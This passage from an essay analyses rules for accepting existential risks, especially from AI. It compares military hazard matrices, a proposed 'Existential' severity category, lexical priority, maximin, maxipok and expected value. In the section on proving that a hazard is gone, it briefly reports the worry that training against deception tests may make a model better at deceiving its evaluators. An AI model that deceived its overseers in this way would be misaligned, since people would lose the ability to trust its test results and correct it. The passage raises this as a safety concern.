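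Rogero then extends the matrix to human extinction and enters the survey estimate of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that in a mature industry, a risk like that would lead to "an immediate and urgent halt to operations," and that senior experts would work on the problem until their estimates were much lower.

This is a strong argument if the survey estimate is even roughly right, but it isn't severity-dominant, because the halt depends on the probability being high and ends when it is low enough. The argument also doesn't settle what should happen to a hazard at 5 in 10 million. That is below Compton's limit, but if the refinery norm tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 82 trillion a year, and the hazard would exceed it more than a million times over.

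A public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 comes closer to a permission rule. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signers name no probability that would justify going ahead. But scientists would still have to decide what "safely" means, and some would surely accept a small remaining risk.

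Other proposals take probability into account throughout. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded severity scales, with an example range that ends at 10 million deaths, and also discusses how to estimate the likelihood of intolerable risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, an extinction hazard that scores 1 on likelihood and 4 on the other two gets 16, the same as a hazard that scores 4 on likelihood and 2 on the other two.

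### The argument that AI thresholds are too weak

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also want stricter rules for AI, but with explicit risk thresholds rather than rules that ignore probability. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have replaced established engineering methods with vaguer ones that wouldn't be good enough for defense or other safety-critical systems.

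They compare AI safety cases with safety integrity levels, a common way of specifying how reliable a protective system has to be. At the strictest level, the system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. An AI safety case, by contrast, may contain the claim that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving a number. They also criticize a US military task force on AI for evaluating models' general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice.

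Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks but let others decide which to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West would probably oppose a special rule for extinction. They call existential risks from AI "speculative" and think the industry uses them, together with talk of an arms race, to justify lower safety standards and faster military adoption. A severity-dominant rule should have the opposite effect, since it could only slow adoption. But if AI companies wrote the rule for themselves, it might well let them judge which hazards qualified, and Khlaaf and Myers West object to that arrangement.

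Their criticism of undefined claims is convincing. Their description of MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk is less convincing, because the standard sets no maximum probability. If the Pentagon held an AI system to MIL-STD-882E, it would get a documented assessment and a signature, but no guaranteed level of safety.

### A draft Category 0

Suppose a program wanted to add a severity-dominant rule to MIL-STD-882E. It could put a new category above Catastrophic, with this wording:

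> **Existential (0):** Could result in human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, including permanent loss of human control over humanity's collective future, even if no one dies.

Category 0 would change the extinction hazard's code from 1E, which a program manager can accept, to 0E. The effect of the new code would depend on the form of the rule.

| Form | Rule for Category 0 | Result for the extinction hazard | Where probability returns |
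|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rating | Codes 0A to 0E are all High | The component or defense acquisition executive may accept it if the users' representative agrees | In the executive's decision |
| Design rule | No one or two failures or human errors may cause the outcome; ratings are the same as for Catastrophic | If the design passes, the program manager may accept it as Medium | In the rating, once the design has passed |
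| Acceptance ban | Nobody may accept codes 0A to 0E | The program can't expose people to it | In deciding whether the scenario is credible |
| Permission rule | Work starts only after outside reviewers confirm code 0F (Eliminated) | The program doesn't start | In deciding what counts as "cannot happen" |

The minimum rating would be the smallest change. Catastrophic hazards are already rated High at the three most likely levels, so only codes 0D and 0E would differ from the Catastrophic row. It would also help with small risks that add up across programs. In the earlier example of 200 programs, every hazard would reach a few senior officials, who might notice the combined probability.

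The drawback is that the rating would no longer depend on probability. A program that cut the chance of extinction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million would still be rated High. So would one with a chance of 5 in 10 quadrillion, even though it would have about 1,200 times fewer expected deaths than the worn hoist. The official would need to see the estimate as well as the rating.

A design rule makes better use of the evidence engineers can get. A probability of 5 in 10 million could come from one lock, or from three independent locks that each fail about once in 126 times. The calculated risk is the same, but the rule rejects the single lock and allows the three. Engineers can test a lock that fails once in 126 times, but they could never test the single lock enough to confirm its failure rate. Showing that the three locks fail independently would still be necessary, and is often the hardest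 part.

Under the acceptance ban, the program could still proceed if engineers reduced the hazard's severity instead of its probability. A laboratory might replace a dangerous virus with a strain that can't spread between people. An accident could still kill a technician, but the hazard would then be Catastrophic rather than Existential, and an official could accept it.

### Whether the standard allows it

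Under the Department of Defense standard, a program needs formal approval to add a row to the matrix or make any other change to the tables. The policy of the relevant military department or agency governs that approval, and the new versions "shall be derived from Tables I through III."

The minimum rating would probably pass this test, at least for extinction. Extinction already counts as Catastrophic because people die, so the new category only splits an existing one and changes two ratings. The standard doesn't define "derived," but officials seem to read the word fairly loosely, since the Arnold test complex's version has three risk levels instead of four.

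Permanent disempowerment without deaths is harder to include, because nothing in the severity table resembles it and the clause doesn't cover the definition of a mishap. Even so, the Space and Missile Systems Center added the loss of a space system's mission capability to its definitions of both mishap and severity. A military department can apparently approve definitions that include new kinds of harm, although losing the use of a satellite is much closer to ordinary equipment damage than losing control of civilization is.

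The design rule doesn't need the clause. Contracts can add requirements for reducing hazards, as the launch safety task does, so a program could write the rule into its contract without changing the matrix.

A program couldn't impose the acceptance ban this way. Senior officials get their authority to accept risks from a Department of Defense instruction, and the standard gives the department's acquisition instruction precedence over its own text. The standard also defines only four risk levels, none of which rules out acceptance. A contract could list Category 0 as unacceptable, but that would bind the contractor, not the official. Banning acceptance by officials would require a change to the instruction or a law.

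The permission rule would go even further beyond the standard. The standard requires officials to accept known hazards before exposing people to them, but doesn't require anyone to prove an unlisted hazard is absent. It also calls for programs to reduce risk only within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, whereas a permission rule would stop a program however much the delay cost.

### Hazards classed just below the line

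If Category 0 had strict consequences, programs would have a reason to keep their hazards out of it. An analyst could describe an engineered virus as a cause of "a severe pandemic" and code it 1E, which would let the program manager accept the risk. The incentive grows with the strictness of the rule, since a minimum rating would only require a senior official's signature, while an acceptance ban would end the program.

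The FAA classes an aircraft failure as catastrophic if it would cause "multiple fatalities," and its guidance counts two as multiple. But the next class down, hazardous, includes fatal injuries to "a relatively small number" of people other than the flight crew, which could also describe two passengers. If the failure is classed as hazardous, a single part may cause it and the probability limit is 100 times looser. Canada's aviation regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, explaining in the Federal Register that the change would conflict with long-standing practice and with the European definition.

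Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and expect it under the AI Act, which leaves many assessments to the companies. A company could treat any harm it has never observed as having zero probability, which would reward it for collecting less data. It could also choose a unit that makes the risk look small. A one-in-a-billion chance of harm per conversation becomes an 86 percent chance of at least one harmful conversation a year if there are two billion conversations a year.

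A severity-dominant rule removes the reason to manipulate probability estimates in these ways, but people can still manipulate severity estimates. Lowering the threshold for Category 0 would make that harder, but the category would then include far too much. If the ban on acceptance started at a million deaths, as the top category does in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, some large dams could never operate. A severity-dominant rule therefore needs a much narrower top category than a survey scale does.

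It would be better to take the classification away from the program. Any hazard that could kill more than, say, a million people could go to outside reviewers, and the analyst would have to explain what would keep the disaster from causing extinction. This creates a second threshold at a million deaths, but programs would gain less by staying below it, because crossing it would only trigger a review.

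### Which scenarios are credible

Analysts usually score the worst credible scenario rather than the worst imaginable one. In Rogero's example from the oil industry, a reactor explosion is credible and a meteor strike on the plant is not. Both are physically possible, so the meteor strike is presumably excluded because it is so unlikely. An acceptance ban that applied only to credible scenarios would therefore still depend on a rough probability judgment.

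People disagree about this judgment for AI. Rogero treats human extinction as a credible scenario and builds the whole assessment on it. Khlaaf and Myers West want thresholds based on "concrete and substantiated" risks. Under Category 0, an analyst who agreed with Rogero could stop a program, while one who agreed with Khlaaf and Myers West would let the same program through without logging the hazard.

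The FAA's test for unforeseeable failures might work better than the word "credible." Under that test, an analyst could drop an extinction scenario only if every knowledgeable, experienced person would reject it, so one well-informed dissenter would keep it in the log. Extinction from AI would probably stay in, given the survey estimate Rogero uses.

But experts can agree that a disaster is possible without identifying a hazard engineers can fix. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts in their survey may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. A design rule needs a particular pathway, because engineers have to know where the first safeguard is before they can add a second.

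The same test could also stop harmless projects. An acceptance ban might have blocked the Brookhaven collider, because physicists took strangelets seriously enough to review the danger. An exception for disasters that established physics rules out, like the FAA's exception for physically implausible failures, would probably have let it run. AI developers have no equally well-established theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, so they couldn't use the same exception.

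### Proving that a hazard is gone

It is easy to show that some hazards are gone, because someone has removed the dangerous thing itself. If engineers replace a flammable battery with one that can't burn, they can point to the new battery as evidence. Similarly, a laboratory can show that it has destroyed its only sample of a virus.

Eliminating the risk is much harder if the program is meant to keep the dangerous thing and control it. Rogero writes that engineers know they cannot eliminate risk completely, so they report the risk that remains after their safety measures. If he is right, a permission rule that required true elimination would permanently prohibit any AI system capable of causing extinction. Regulators could adopt the nuclear definition and accept "extremely unlikely" with high confidence, but developers would then have to justify a tiny probability again.

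Tests can't prove that a failure has been eliminated either, because some failures are hidden. A driver notices a flat tire at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Rogero worries that AI training can turn visible failures into hidden ones. If developers test a model for deception and then train it to pass the test, the model may become honest or just better at deceiving them, and its test results could look the same either way.

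Airlines find hidden failures by inspecting parts at set intervals. This works because a mechanic can see whether a valve has jammed. Nobody has an equally reliable way to inspect a neural network, so reviewers who had to confirm that an AI extinction hazard was Eliminated would have to rely mostly on the developer's argument.

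## Arguments for and against ranking outcomes by severity first

The simplest argument for letting severity override probability is that extinction is infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) come close to this view in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which discusses AI safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use). If deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe or total disempowerment, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite."

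Infinite severity makes probability irrelevant, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then has the same expected loss as certain extinction.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, the second a 1 percent chance and the third a one-in-100-million chance. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor may choose any of them. The same problem arises whenever every option carries some risk of death.

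As a solution, Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable." The person responsible for a risk can stop reducing it once the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works for finite harms, but if removing the last one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth an infinite amount, no cost is disproportionate. The principle therefore helps only if extinction has a finite severity. Feakins and colleagues may intend this, since they say only that the severity would "appear" infinite.

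Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that extinction does infinite harm. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and extinction lasts forever, whereas the gains from taking a risk are "necessarily finite."

Permanence doesn't seem to make extinction infinitely bad. Humanity would die out eventually anyway, so extinction takes away a long but finite future. And if permanence makes a loss infinite, it should also make a gain infinite, such as the eradication of a disease. Taleb and colleagues also make the weaker claim that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. This claim is much easier to accept and is compatible with a finite severity.

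### Lexical ranking

A lexical rule gives extinction priority without making it infinitely bad. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under such a rule, an official should choose option B over option A if either of these is true:

- B has a lower probability of extinction.
- Both have the same probability of extinction, and B has the higher expected value in every other respect.

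The official can now prefer one in a billion to one in a thousand, and Smith's doctor can choose the safest drug.

Stefánsson (2024) examines a rule of this kind in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches proposed the rule in 2021 because they wanted a precise version of the precautionary principle, which people often summarize as "better safe than sorry" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*).

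The lexical rule satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity means that people should risk any outcome, however bad, if its chance is small enough and the possible gain is good enough. Most people behave this way about their own deaths. They'll drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, although they know the drive could kill them.

A defender of the lexical rule could reply that extinction is different from one person's death, and that rejecting continuity only for extinction isn't irrational. Even when limited to extinction, though, the rule has extreme results. Suppose option A has a 1.000 in a billion chance of causing extinction, while option B has a 1.001 in a billion chance and would save 10 million lives. The rule favors A, so an official who follows it gives up 10 million lives to avoid an extra extinction risk of one in a trillion, or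 about 0.008 expected deaths.

The second part of the rule would also hardly ever apply, because two options almost never have exactly the same probability of extinction. Building a hospital might make extinction very slightly more or less likely, perhaps through its effect on who goes into medical research. Under the lexical rule, whether to build it would depend on that effect, though nobody could say whether it raises or lowers the risk.

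An obvious repair is to treat nearly equal probabilities as equal, but the rule can then produce circular rankings. Suppose officials choosing among three plans ignore differences in probability of less than one in a million.

| Plan | Added chance of extinction | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| X | None | 1,000 |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | 2,000 |
| Z | 1.2 in a million | 3,000 |

Y beats X because their risks count as equal and Y saves more lives. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because the difference between their risks is too large to ignore. So whichever plan the officials choose, the rule ranks another above it.

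Stefánsson finds a related problem in deciding which harms get priority. In one example, a government considering a pandemic lockdown has decided that a certain number of patients in intensive care would be catastrophic. Its experts all expect fewer than that without a lockdown, so the government weighs the patients against the economic cost. Then an unreliable expert says the number could reach the threshold. Because he might be right, the possibility of even one more patient means that no economic gain could now justify avoiding a lockdown. A vague threshold would avoid this sudden change, but Stefánsson argues that it leads either to circular choices or to situations in which every option is forbidden.

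Extinction may avoid this problem, because either somebody survives or nobody does. Stefánsson grants this for the sake of argument, but notes the objection that extinction is also a matter of degree if what counts is how many people ever live. Permanent disempowerment seems much more vulnerable to the problem. People can lose more or less control over their future, so whoever wrote the rule would have to choose a point at which slightly less control outweighed everything else.

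Bartha and DesRoches also defend the lexical rule on practical grounds. When officials know too little to calculate expected values, a simple rule might lead to better decisions even if it isn't strictly correct. The lexical rule needs less information because an official has to know only which option is more likely to cause extinction, not by how much. That may be enough to choose between two designs of the same dangerous machine.

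### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin requires no probabilities at all. People compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and under option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors B. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, A might look better, but in this example nobody knows the chances.

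Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. In 2006 he proposed using it when a situation meets three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the amount that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

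He added that the threat must be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

Advanced AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) appeals to something like them when it argues that extreme severity and unknown likelihood together call for the precautionary principle. But its version of the principle is much milder than maximin and holds that people should evaluate such risks carefully before taking them. The paper also cites surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence above 10 percent, which is high enough that severity wouldn't need to override probability.

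The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He thinks Gardiner's conditions make maximin nearly trivial, since people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Without the second condition, maximin is less trivial but harder to justify.

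Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people know the probabilities, and maximin is for cases where they don't. But he also thinks total ignorance is rare in regulation. An official who believes that the chance of extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 has information that maximin would ignore.

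The rule also fails if extinction is possible whatever people do. Canceling a dangerous program doesn't rule out an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so canceling and continuing have the same worst outcome. Bostrom pointed out that people following maximin would then have to choose whatever was best assuming humanity was about to die out, which might well mean enjoying the time left.

Sunstein's own proposal is less extreme. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when costs are immediate and benefits come much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

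The first two reasons don't require severity to override probability, because people who underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe could correct the estimate. The correction might be large, since people in the experiments wanted extinction to be at least 30 percent likely before making it society's top priority. Only Sunstein's third reason supports a rule that works without probabilities, and by 2024 he was recommending that each case be judged by how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it.

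### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom's maxipok rule also puts existential outcomes first. It is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, it uses probabilities, so an official can tell a large risk of extinction from a small one. It also covers permanent disempowerment, because an outcome in which people survive but lose most of their future doesn't count as OK.

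Maxipok resembles the first part of the lexical rule, but Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb and accepts that other things matter morally. He reasons that if an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of an enormous future, the action that does most to prevent one will usually have the highest expected value.

However, maxipok can lead to poor choices because it counts all OK outcomes as equal. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. One policy would raise that chance to 91 percent. Another would leave it at 90 percent but make the future twice as good if humanity avoided catastrophe. Maxipok ranks the first policy higher. But if a normal future is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth nothing, the first policy has an expected value of 91 and the second has 180.

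Bostrom could reply that policies like the second one are rare, because people have little lasting influence over how good the distant future will be. Maxipok is a good guide if that's true, but a poor one if decisions made soon could set the distribution of power or the treatment of minorities for millions of years without quite causing a catastrophe.

Maxipok also ranks all catastrophes equally. Neither extinction nor a future of endless suffering is an OK outcome, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

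### The argument from ruin

Gamblers who lose everything can't win it back, because they have nothing left to bet. Humanity likewise couldn't recover from extinction, though a company can recover from a bad year and a country from most disasters. Taleb and colleagues think this is why ordinary risk management fails for dangers that could destroy humanity.

Small risks of ruin also add up. If each exposure has the same probability p of causing extinction and the exposures are independent, the chance that at least one of n exposures does so is

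1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p is one in a million, the total over 1,000 exposures is 0.09995 percent, or just under 1 in 1,000, and it rises with more exposures.

| Exposures, each at one in a million | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though ruin were inevitable. They argue that a risk that seems reasonable once will seem just as reasonable the next time. An official who approves a one-in-a-million risk has no obvious reason to refuse a second or a thousandth.

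The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether people repeat the risk and how quickly it falls. If they take a one-in-a-million risk only once, the total chance of ruin is one in a million. Even endless exposures don't make ruin certain if each is sufficiently safer than the last. If the first has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin and every later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds two in a million.

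The exposures might not be independent either. Suppose physicists think there's a one-in-a-million chance that the laws of nature allow a new machine to destroy the Earth, in which case it will do so on its first run. If the first run is safe, so is every other run. A thousand runs then carry a total risk of one in a million, a thousand times lower than the formula gives. The formula is better suited to risks like equipment faults, because the equipment could fail each time it is used.

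The argument does establish that officials can't judge a small existential risk in isolation. They need a limit on total risk that includes future uses and other programs. For example, if a society would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from 1,000 similar activities combined, it could allow each one a chance of about 1 in a million. Such a limit isn't a severity-dominant rule, since people still have to estimate every probability.

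### Everyday actions with a tiny chance of extinction

Nobody can prove that an everyday action, such as dropping a pencil, has no chance of causing extinction. If every possibility counts, a ban on accepting any risk of extinction would forbid driving to work. The lexical rule, which ranks outcomes by severity first, would require people to choose the route least likely to lead, through some chain of accidents, to a nuclear war.

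Taleb and colleagues answer several versions of this objection. They say crossing the road isn't a relevant comparison because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They also reject the idea that scratching your nose could end life on Earth, the way a butterfly's wings supposedly cause a hurricane. Large systems have many small moving parts, and most small disturbances die out. Life has survived trillions of natural variations, so they think people can treat the risk from such variations as practically zero.

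This argument is sensible, but it is about probability. Surviving trillions of small disturbances is evidence that each is very unlikely to be fatal, not that it can't be. Taleb and colleagues therefore reintroduce probability when they write "practically zero."

Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, writes that scholars all seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. Sunstein notices a puzzle in Gardiner's version of this condition. If people can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, they must know something about its probability, even though the principle is for cases in which they don't.

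Severity-first ranking can still be defended against this puzzle. An official can know that one danger is extremely unlikely without being able to say whether a more likely one has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance. A severity-first rule could therefore ignore the first danger and apply in full to the second. But the results would then depend on the probability cut-off, which someone has to choose.

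### Risks of not acting

Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) argued that a universal demand for precaution would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all." One example involving existential risk is a project to deflect large asteroids. It might go wrong in some unforeseen way, but without it humanity would have no defense against a collision.

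Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the source of a danger to adding a new intervention, which is likely to have unintended harmful side effects. They say people should invoke the risk of inaction only with great care. They compare arguing that genetically modified crops are necessary to prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

Their advice makes sense when people are causing the danger and can stop, but it doesn't help with an asteroid, which will keep coming unless someone intervenes. The comparison with Russian roulette also assumes that genetically modified crops carry a serious risk of ruin, which is the point in dispute. By 2024 Sunstein thought the crops looked "badly out of date" as a case for precaution, and he cited their value as a cheap source of nutrition for very poor people.

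Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out in an engineered pandemic this century. A new defensive technology would halve that chance but would itself have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. The total risk would fall from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

| Rule | Should people build the technology? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical rule | Yes | It lowers the total probability of extinction |
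| Maxipok | Yes, if it doesn't make other existential catastrophes more likely | It raises the probability of an OK outcome |
| Maximin | No clear answer | Extinction is possible either way |
| Acceptance ban | No | The technology could cause extinction |

So the lexical rule and maxipok can handle risks of inaction if people count the risks of both acting and not acting. An acceptance ban applies only to the hazards that a program adds, so in this example it would make extinction more likely.

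Bengio and colleagues want researchers to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that it can check the actions of more dangerous AI agents. If anyone is going to build those agents, a good check on them could make people safer. But the Scientist AI would be a powerful new system, so an official applying a strict ban might not allow it.

Delay may offer a compromise. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* makes a similar case for delaying molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people could use it for billions of years, so there's little reason to hurry. This argument is persuasive if everyone waits, but if only the most careful developers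 do, the delay could leave the technology to less careful ones.

### Splitting one hazard into many

A cut-off for negligible probabilities would solve the problem of everyday actions, but people could get around it by splitting one hazard into many. Suppose a rule ignores any chance of extinction below one in a million. A program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, spread evenly over 2,000 different faults. If engineers list each fault as a separate hazard, each has a probability of about 1 in 2 million, and the rule ignores all 2,000.

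This can happen without any dishonesty. Engineers often list faults separately because each one needs its own repair. Stefánsson describes the same problem with chemicals. A precautionary rule might allow each chemical in a group when regulators consider it alone but forbid the group as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. To apply the rule safely, a regulator would have to remember every past decision and foresee every future one.

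Regulators could apply the cut-off to each program's total risk. That would stop engineers from splitting hazards within a program, but managers could still divide one program into several. Regulators could instead add up the risk from all human activity, but that total is surely above one in a million, so the cut-off would no longer exempt any risk.

Smith tries to avoid this by defining negligible risks in terms of how abnormal an outcome is, instead of how improbable. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. Winning a lottery is very unlikely but not abnormal, since someone has to win, while a fair coin turning into a bird would be abnormal. Splitting a risk doesn't make it negligible under this definition, because a list of possible events is only as abnormal as the least abnormal one on it. If one of the 2,000 faults is an ordinary mechanical failure, engineers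 can't make it abnormal by listing it separately.

But if all 2,000 faults were abnormal, officials could ignore them however large their combined probability was. That's a serious drawback when the outcome is extinction. It's also unclear whether extinction from a new technology counts as abnormal, because people have no experience of what normally happens with that technology.

The lexical rule without a cut-off avoids this problem because it compares the total probability of extinction under each option, but it has a problem with budgets. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the rest.

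A lexical rule could at least guide how money is divided among catastrophic risks. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, prove results about the best way to distribute resources among several such risks under this kind of rule. For extinction, the money should go wherever it lowers the total probability most. But as long as another billion dollars could lower that probability at all, even by one in a trillion, the rule would not allow any of it to go to hospitals.

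### Comparison with expected value

Ordinary expected value avoids most of these difficulties. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means about eight, so officials can tell them apart. Officials can also weigh the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing. Splitting a hazard into 2,000 parts makes no difference, because the expected deaths from the parts add up to the original total.

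The main objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses can dominate expected value too. On the highest estimate mentioned earlier, extinction might prevent as many as 10<sup>58</sup> future lives. Multiplying that by 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, the upper bound one physicist gave for the probability of a black-hole disaster at CERN, gives an expected loss of 10<sup>18</sup> lives, over 100 million times the number of people alive today. Nobody would or should close the laboratory because of that figure.

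This is a serious problem for anyone who counts such enormous futures, but severity-dominant rules don't solve it. Under expected value, a chance of 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> dominates only if the possible loss is big enough, whereas under a lexical rule it outweighs any ordinary benefit, whatever the size of the loss. A probability cut-off would help either approach, but people could evade it by splitting hazards.

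Limiting how severe an outcome can be rated would also help. If officials count only people alive now, the CERN figure comes to less than one death in 10<sup>30</sup>. They could instead set a ceiling on the value of the future, so that possible lives beyond some number would add almost nothing. Either limit is an ethical judgment, and a person who agrees with Parfit would find the first much too low.

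Maximizing expected value can also lead to near-certain ruin. Suppose humanity could repeatedly take a gamble with a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of its future and a 49 percent chance of extinction. Each gamble raises the expected value by 2 percent, so someone who maximizes expected value should keep accepting. After 100 gambles, the expected value would be about seven times as high, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be about 6 in 10<sup>30</sup>. This seems a better argument from ruin than the one about small risks adding up, because the expected value calculation already includes the accumulated risk and still favors gambling. The reply is that no real gamble could keep doubling the value of the future, so someone maximizing expected value would eventually stop as that value approached its limit.

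In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) takes a middle position, arguing that people can reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, while still counting the good ones. In one of her examples, a person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the rest of the weight to the worse one. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, survival gets a weight of 0.999<sup>2</sup>, or 0.998, and extinction gets about 0.002, twice its probability. If the person used the tenth power instead, extinction's weight would be almost ten times its probability.

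Buchak also argues that when people make decisions for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should be as cautious as any reasonable person would be. Those others include almost everyone an existential hazard could kill. Her approach would justify extra caution without requiring officials to ignore 10 million lives for the sake of a one-in-a-trillion risk. But a twofold or tenfold increase in caution is small compared with the uncertainty in the probability of extinction, which can easily span a factor of 10,000.

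Uncertainty about probabilities is the best remaining argument for putting severity first, since an expected value calculated from guessed probabilities is also a guess. Some economists reply that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

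Officials may not need an exact probability, though. Sunstein describes break-even analysis, in which they work out how large a policy's benefit would have to be to justify its cost. They could also work out how much a policy would have to reduce the probability of extinction. Suppose a new technology would save a million lives a year, and delaying it for ten years would make it safer. The delay would result in 10 million deaths. If only people alive now count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 820. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives also count, the break-even point is about 1 in a billion.

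An official who thought the delay would lower the risk by between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 would reach the same answer whether or not future lives counted, without having to choose a number in that range. If the range ran from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, the answer would depend on whether future lives counted. Better probability estimates wouldn't settle that. Ranking extinction first would settle it only if people had already agreed that avoiding extinction was worth 10 million lives.
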